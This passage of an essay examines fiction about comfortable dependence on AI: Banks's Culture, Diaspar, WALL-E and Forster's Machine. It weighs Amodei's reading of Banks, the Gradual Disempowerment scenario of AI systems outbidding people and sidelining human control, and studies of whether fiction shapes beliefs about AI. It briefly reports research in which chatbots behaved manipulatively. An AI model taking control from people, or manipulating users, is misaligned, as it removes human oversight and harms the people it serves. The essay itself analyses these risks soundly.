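Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a fuller account in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about AI's potential benefits. He warns early on against describing the future in a science fiction tone, because that tone carries so much cultural baggage, but he discusses *The Player of Games* at the end. He writes that the Culture rests on principles like those in his essay. In the novel, Gurgeh beats the emperor of Azad at a game in which a player's strategy tends to reflect his whole outlook. Amodei concludes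 that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy" even in a game designed by a ruthless society.

Boucher and McAvan read this remark as a claim that AI will cut short competition and violence. Amodei's own reason has less to do with AI. He thinks fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy tend to win because they gradually bring people over to the same side, and that AI could speed up a movement already under way.

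Amodei may be right, but the novel is weak evidence, because Banks invented the game and decided who would win. Amodei also leaves out the help Gurgeh had from Special Circumstances, the Culture's covert operations branch, so a reader could just as well conclude that Gurgeh won because the Culture had much better spies.

Amodei also touches on dependence in a section on work and meaning, where he argues that a task isn't pointless just because an AI could do it better. He observes that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and that this doesn't seem to trouble them much. The Hub tells Ziller roughly the same thing, though Amodei doesn't connect his argument with Banks.

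He finds it harder to say how people would get an income once their labour was no longer worth paying for. One possibility he mentions is that AI systems might run the economy and give people resources for whatever the systems judged worth rewarding, based ultimately on human values. He adds that all the arrangements he lists could have many problems.

This arrangement would be almost pure comfortable dependence. People might be very well off, but only because the systems kept rewarding them, like the slave with a kind master in Pettit's account of freedom. Amodei does not discuss whether people could take the economy back if they came to dislike what the systems rewarded. He names autonomy among the values that win, but it seems that autonomy would be hardest to keep under this arrangement.

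### Have they misread him?

The novelist Charles Stross complained in 2023 that technology billionaires have mistaken cautionary tales for a road map. Banks's admirers can fairly reply that he intended the Culture as a utopia. Boucher and McAvan make a subtler criticism. They think the novels use irony to balance utopia and dystopia, and that executives miss the irony. Without it, the novels seem to justify a superior mind manipulating lesser ones for a good end. They also think the promise of future abundance helps to excuse lost jobs and concentrated power now.

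They then suggest that Musk sees himself as the Excession, the mysterious object from a higher civilisation, pursuing a goal that only he can see. Their evidence is mainly the name of a company, but Musk also names his landing platforms after Banks's comic ships and may simply enjoy the names. Nothing they quote from Hassabis or Amodei shows either man approving of Special Circumstances. They concede that fiction doesn't strictly determine what these people do, and claim only that it supplies a respectable vocabulary for justifying their actions.

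The critics also make mistakes. They describe Horza as a defector from the Culture, though he never belonged to it, and they mistake SpaceX's platforms for rockets. Their argument doesn't depend on these details.

The criticism is stronger when it is about ownership. Nobody owns a Mind, and the Culture began by breaking away from states and companies. A company that builds very powerful AI and keeps control of it looks more like one of those companies than like the Culture.

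An executive could fairly reply that he admires the Culture without claiming to follow its route, but then he can learn very little about his own job from the novels. An AI company has to decide how to build its systems, who controls them and what to do if they turn out badly, whereas Banks set his stories thousands of years after the Culture had settled such questions.

### When a comfortable world counts as a catastrophe

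Critch and Krueger left comfortable but disappointing futures out of their agenda. The philosopher Toby Ord includes the worst of them among existential catastrophes. In *The Precipice* (2020), he sorts inescapable dystopias by who wants them. Everyone may dislike their world but be unable to coordinate to change it. A small group may want it and force it on everyone else. Or most people may be mistaken in wanting it, because it falls far short of what they could have achieved.

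People in a dystopia they want can be perfectly content and still be living in a catastrophe. Of the six worlds, Diaspar comes closest to this, since its citizens love their city and would be horrified to leave, although the arrangement turns out not to be permanent. The others are harder to classify. Vashti and her friends want the Machine, but Kuno is forced to live under it. Mond and the humanoids impose a way of life and then make people want it, Mond by growing people in bottles and the humanoids by surgery. Ord's division is less stable than it looks, because a ruler with the right conditioning techniques could turn a dystopia that people hate into one they love within a generation.

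In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how humanity might drift into a world that nobody chose, without any AI rebelling. They argue that today's economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work, spending and taxes. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. If AI replaced most workers, institutions could prosper without ordinary people and would have less reason to look after them.

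Russell makes a similar argument about learning. He thinks people learn because they have to, just as Kulveit and colleagues think institutions treat people decently largely because they have to. In both arguments, AI removes a need whose benefits had gone unnoticed.

Competition would make the change hard to resist. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that let AI make decisions more quickly. Butler's professor made the same argument about people who refused a better machine. Governments might step in, but companies that had grown rich from AI could use their money to influence policy and public opinion, which would make them even richer.

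In the harsher outcome that Kulveit and colleagues consider, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. In the milder one, which they call relative disempowerment, people remain rich, perhaps living on investments or a basic income while the economy grows quickly. But they have less and less say in what the economy is for, and eventually nearly all of it might serve purposes that no human understands. Citing Ord, Kulveit and colleagues write that this would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if the quality of life never fell. Kulveit's co-author David Krueger had helped to set such futures aside in 2020.

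Life in the milder outcome might feel much like life aboard the Axiom. But no chief executive would have given a secret order, and there would be no single set of controls for a captain to take back. In that respect it would be closer to Forster's story than to the film, because Forster's Central Committee announces changes that it did not really cause. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the comfort would last, because nothing would ensure that the economy kept providing it.

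Without that doubt, their case depends on what they mean by human potential. If it means good lives, knowledge and art, then the Culture, with its thirty trillion healthy and educated people, has fulfilled a great deal of it. If it means people deciding for themselves what their civilisation does, the Culture has lost much of it to the Minds. Ord doesn't say what the best future would be, and would rather humanity kept its options open and took a long time to think about it. The Culture's people have kept a great many options, though perhaps not the option of taking power back from the Minds.

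## Whether fiction changes beliefs about AI, and whether it should

When Russell uses Forster and Amodei uses Banks, both assume that a story can legitimately influence what people believe about AI. Whether stories do so is a separate question. Fiction may reflect fears that people already have, change what they believe or feel, or change what they decide. Researchers have fairly good evidence that it reflects fears, a little evidence that it changes feelings, and almost none that it changes decisions.

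### Ease and obsolescence

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for their 2019 paper *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* and identified four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then stop needing one another. They hope for power over others but fear that the machines will turn on them. Comfortable dependence belongs mainly to the fourth pair, the hope for ease (a life free of work) and the fear of obsolescence (becoming redundant).

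Cave and Dihal connect each hope about AI to a corresponding fear through the idea of control. This fits "With Folded Hands", where Aurora welcomes the free trial and then finds she cannot end it. It fits the Culture less well, because people there are redundant, live in ease, and mostly enjoy it.

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked the British public about all eight ideas. The market research company GfK surveyed 1,078 people online for the BBC and weighted their answers to represent the United Kingdom. Only the 85 per cent who had heard of AI were asked to rate each idea from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and then to rate how likely it was. The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10 as definite answers.

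| Idea | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

More people had heard of obsolescence than of an uprising, and slightly more people worried about it. Between 33 and 40 per cent, depending on their age, expected obsolescence to affect them personally, compared with 20 to 23 per cent for an uprising.

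The wording makes these figures hard to apply to comfortable dependence. The sentence about ease said only that computers might do more everyday tasks for us. The one about obsolescence said that we might become "over reliant on machines" and that AI might replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising. Cave and colleagues admit they meant it to be about jobs and included relationships by mistake. Someone afraid of losing her wages would have called herself concerned, but nobody in the Culture or aboard the Axiom needs wages. The sentence about an uprising said only that computers might become "more powerful than us", without mentioning a revolt, which is as true of the Culture as of *The Terminator*.

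Cave and colleagues found surprisingly little enthusiasm for one of the hopes they presented, AI as "the perfect friend", always ready to listen. Of the people asked, 30 per cent were concerned and 11 per cent were excited. The researchers suggest that many people see the same situation behind a hope and its matching fear, and react to that situation regardless of how it is presented. If so, a fair number of people would distrust the Culture before reading any of Banks's novels.

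The survey shows that the public shares the fears found in stories, but not that stories caused them. When 622 people described AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction. They named films and series such as *A.I.* and *The Terminator*, and nobody named *WALL-E*.

### What students take from films

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked more closely at how people use stories. They interviewed 60 Budapest undergraduates who were not studying science or engineering, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student really expected.

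Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without a prompt. They easily imagined bad futures, and about a third of the students sometimes gave a film title instead of a description. One worried that people would no longer be useful and would sit at home all day as in *WALL-E*. Another said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he hadn't seen it. Their descriptions of good futures were shorter and vaguer. Most were about ease, with robots doing the cooking, cleaning and washing-up.

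Hardly anyone took the films as predictions. Six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Students usually thought that it contains some truth, greatly exaggerated, and that the worst of it is a century or two away. A few disliked the gloom so much that they had become more hopeful about AI. The students in the later group, many of whom had used ChatGPT or similar programs, relied more on their own experience and less on films.

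Vicsek and Pinter conclude that science fiction limits what people can picture more than it affects what they expect. Their interviews make this plausible, but they had no comparison group of students who had grown up without science fiction films. Disasters may be easier to describe than contentment even for people who have never seen such films.

### Experiments with stories

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used a survey to test whether people who watch science fiction have different attitudes to AI. Even a strong link would not show whether films shape those attitudes or people who already hold them choose the films. To find out, researchers have to give a story to some people and not to others.

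The most recent experiments do not directly test whether fiction changes beliefs about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports surveys of people before and after they received randomly assigned briefing packets. One packet contained articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI, but none contained fiction. PsyPost's *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* describes experiments in which nearly 1,000 people read one of three short stories, including a science fiction story. The researchers studied awe and how strongly readers identified with all humanity, but did not ask about AI.

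Other researchers, at the MIT Media Lab, found that people who expect a chatbot to be manipulative can draw that behaviour out of it. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* takes this as a sign that frightening fiction may be self-fulfilling. But Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, explained in ASU News' *Friend or foe?* that they influenced people with a simple statement about the chatbot. A statement people read just before a chat may affect them very differently from a film they saw years ago.

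The most informative test of a film is an older study, *Meaning Through Fiction*, in which Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about the inventor of a time machine and has nothing to do with robots.

Students who saw *Robot and Frank* scored a full point higher, on a five-point scale, on how clearly they understood what a care robot could do. The difference was almost as large about sixteen days later. But on willingness to use such a robot, they scored only 0.16 of a point higher just after the film and 0.12 at the follow-up, and either difference could easily be due to chance.

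Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect of about 0.3. Students who understood the robots better tended to feel that using them fitted their principles, and those students were more willing to use them. But the researchers randomised only the film, and the later links are correlations, so they can't show that understanding the robots made anyone more willing to use them. Appel and colleagues allow that their sample may have been too small to detect a real overall effect. They also suggest that understanding the robots better may have put some students off.

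In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel introduced 75 people to Telenoid, a humanlike robot. Beforehand, some had read a short story about it, some a factual leaflet and some nothing. According to OnFiction (2015), those who had read the story found the robot less eerie and more appealing than the others did. This is evidence that fiction can change how people feel about a robot, at least during one meeting.

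Neither experiment was designed to frighten anyone, so they provide little evidence on whether gloomy films make people afraid of AI. Research on other subjects is mixed. *Empowering Stories* cites evidence that stories can persuade people better than other kinds of writing, but *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* reports that fiction about conspiracies did not persuade its audience.

None of these experiments tested a story of comfortable dependence. If anyone has measured how *Brave New World*, *WALL-E* or a Culture novel affects people's opinions of AI, the result is not well known. *Robot and Frank* comes closest, but it is about one sick man with a helper, in a society that people still run.

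Researchers could run such a test. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) call for experiments that simulate future technologies, vary them in a controlled way and measure how people respond. One group could read about a town whose humanoids leave when the owner asks, and another about the same town with humanoids that refuse. This would test whether exit matters as much as it seems to in the six worlds, and neither version would need to include the physical decline shown in *The Machine Stops*. Rahwan and colleagues accept that such experiments face serious threats to validity. The worst here would be the short duration, since an afternoon in an imaginary town can't show how people would feel after thirty years there, or what their grandchildren would want.

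### From attitudes to decisions

Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* named science fiction as the strongest influence on how the public sees AI. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often, though *WALL-E* came up too. They were giving their opinions and had not measured the effect. Even if fiction does shape how people picture AI, it may not change their decisions about it.

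The evidence that fiction affects decisions is mostly anecdotal, as Appel and colleagues point out. They mention aeronautics pioneers who were inspired by tales of space travel and virtual reality researchers who took questions from cyberpunk novels. These people may be right about what influenced them, but nobody knows what they would have done without the books. Musk named his landing platforms after Banks's ships, but he would presumably have needed the platforms even if he had never read Banks.

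Stories might also affect decisions by changing what voters or customers want. The British survey gives some reason for doubt. One respondent asked, "Who is going to ask me?", and about 62 per cent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops.

### Why a story is not evidence

In a 2007 blog post, Yudkowsky named the mistake of treating a story as if it had happened "generalization from fictional evidence." Suppose someone argues that people who rely on machines will lose the ability to repair them, and offers Vashti's world as an example. Forster invented that world, and he could have written it so that the Mending Apparatus worked for another thousand years. Readers can learn something about Forster from his choice, but they can't learn how often such machines fail.

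Five of the six worlds are bad places to live, but this doesn't make the odds of a bad outcome five in six, because writers choose how their worlds turn out. They can also give good reasons for what happens. Forster's idea that standards fall during a slow decline might well be true, and a psychologist could test it. It would deserve just as much attention if Forster had put it in an essay.

Published stories are not a fair sample of what authors expect. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) lists several reasons why fiction is a poor guide to the future of AI. Authors have to entertain people to make a living. They like to give an AI a body because audiences find that easier to follow. Some groups are heard much less than others, and hardly anyone holds writers responsible for misleading people about the future.

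Utopias are especially hard to make entertaining. One of the Budapest students observed that a world where everybody is happy has less potential for drama. A novelist who believed that people would live well under AI would still have to give the characters some trouble. Banks did this by sending his characters to the edges of the Culture, and most writers do it by making the machines go wrong. Readers therefore encounter far fewer working utopias than they would if authors wrote what they thought likely.

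The need for a dramatic story also distorts fiction's warnings about AI. A people who slowly lost control of their affairs and never regained it would make a poor film, though Ord and *Gradual Disempowerment* both warn of something close to that. Fiction's preference for machines with bodies makes the problem worse. In *WALL-E*, Pixar could turn an autopilot into a ship's wheel with a red eye, but it is hard to see how anyone would draw an economy that no longer needs people.

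Some critics of AI risk make the opposite mistake and treat its resemblance to fiction as evidence against it. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complains that they attack the plots of films and believe they have answered the researchers. In *The Matrix*, machines farm human beings for electricity, although he says a human body produces about as much as a potato. Serious arguments about AI risk never depended on that plot. Vicsek and Pinter also suspect, as Critch and Krueger did, that people dismiss real concerns because they sound like science fiction.

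In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) objects more broadly to the influence of science fiction. He thinks it encourages vague and extreme speculation about AI, both in the industry and among academics who study existential risk. He also thinks it makes some ideas attractive to engineers whether or not they are valid, while other ideas get less attention. He is probably right that fiction affects which ideas get attention. People who grew up on Asimov and Clarke may spend too long thinking about the kinds of machine they read about as children.

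Ideas that people get from fiction can still be true. Jules Verne sent men round the Moon about a century before anyone went there. He was wrong about launching them from a gun, but an engineer shouldn't have rejected the journey because it came from a novel. Likewise, whether institutions would neglect people whose work they no longer needed depends on economics and politics, not on whether a researcher first read about the idea in a journal or a novel.

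*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) defends the genre as a way for the public to reason about AI. Readers can dismiss baseless fears and reconsider ones that had seemed far-fetched. This defence is fair as long as readers also look for reasons outside the story, because a vivid novel can make an unlikely danger feel likely without giving any reason to believe in it.

### What Diaspar can still show

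It is more reasonable for stories to change what people value than what they predict. The author's freedom to choose the outcome is a fault in a forecast but not in a thought experiment, where a philosopher makes up a situation, however improbable, and asks what people think of it. Yudkowsky used fiction this way himself the year after his blog post, when he asked readers whether they would like the Culture better without its Minds.

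Many people would accept the principle that a society is good if its members are safe, healthy and content for as long as possible. Clarke's Diaspar, where a computer has kept a healthy and contented people unchanged for a billion years, meets that standard better than any society in history. A reader who is sure that something is wrong with the city must therefore give up the principle or add something to it. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, so Diaspar is worthless as a forecast. It can still test the principle, because a principle about what is good should also hold in unlikely cases.

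The reader can find out what to add by changing one fact at a time. In the novel, Diaspar holds only a remnant of humanity. If the city would seem much worse if it held the last human beings, the reader probably cares about what humanity as a whole becomes. If it would seem equally bad, the reader is more likely to be objecting to the citizens' own lives.

If the founders had closed the city only a thousand years ago, about one lifetime by its standards, a citizen's days would be much the same as in the novel. So someone who objects to a billion years of this but not to a thousand can't be objecting mainly to what life there is like.

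None of this shows that comfort makes a society stop exploring. Diaspar stopped because Clarke had its founders make everyone afraid of the outside. A real society with an equally good computer might travel constantly.

Judgements about the city can also go wrong. Readers don't always accept an author's premises. Someone may read that the computer never fails, still expect it to, and condemn Diaspar for fear of a breakdown that Clarke has ruled out. Nobody can properly imagine a billion years. Clarke also tells the story through Alvin, who wants to leave. If Jeserac had told it and gone home to his prime numbers at the end, some readers might have judged the city more kindly.

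Clarke's details give the reader a life to consider. A philosopher could avoid some of these distractions by stating the case in two sentences, but a reader who knew only that some people were content and incurious would have little idea what she was judging. It therefore seems better to keep the details and watch for the ones that bias the reader's judgment.

Even Grba allows that science fiction, if treated with caution, may supply metaphors for philosophical thought experiments, though not valid forecasts or assessments of technology. That seems about right. A reader of Clarke may reasonably decide that a closed and contented society would be a great loss, but would still need other sources to learn whether AI is likely to produce one.

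### Hopeful stories to order

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other dangers, has tried to encourage more hopeful stories. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, told Scientific American that every article about the institute's early work on AI risk had a Terminator in it. In the institute's Worldbuilding Competition, teams imagine a plausible and good world in 2045. One entry has a central AI that ensures goods are distributed fairly, and another has digital nations without territory. The institute also helped create the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, for television scripts about fair uses of AI.

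Javorsky argues that people can't work towards a good future if they haven't imagined one. The Budapest interviews give her some support, since the students could describe the end of civilisation in detail but often pictured utopia as better appliances. Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. This makes people think about the transition, which Banks mostly left out.

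As forecasts, the commissioned stories are no better than *The Terminator*, and they may be slightly worse, because the contest rules settle the outcome before the author starts. Adding cheerful stories to gloomy ones doesn't make the collection a fair sample of possible futures. Stories written for a contest also still need a plot. The winning script in the first Blue Sky contest is set in a town where AI serves all the residents equally, until somebody commits the first murder in a generation.

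The stories could be more useful as thought experiments, if their writers say on what terms people live. A world where a central AI distributes goods is a case of comfortable dependence, but readers can't tell whether it is a good one until they know whether people could overrule the AI, find out how it decides, or leave. These questions are easy to forget when the subject is comfort. One of the Budapest students, asked for an ideal future, described robots that are "there to serve and help us", which is very close to the first half of the humanoids' Prime Directive.
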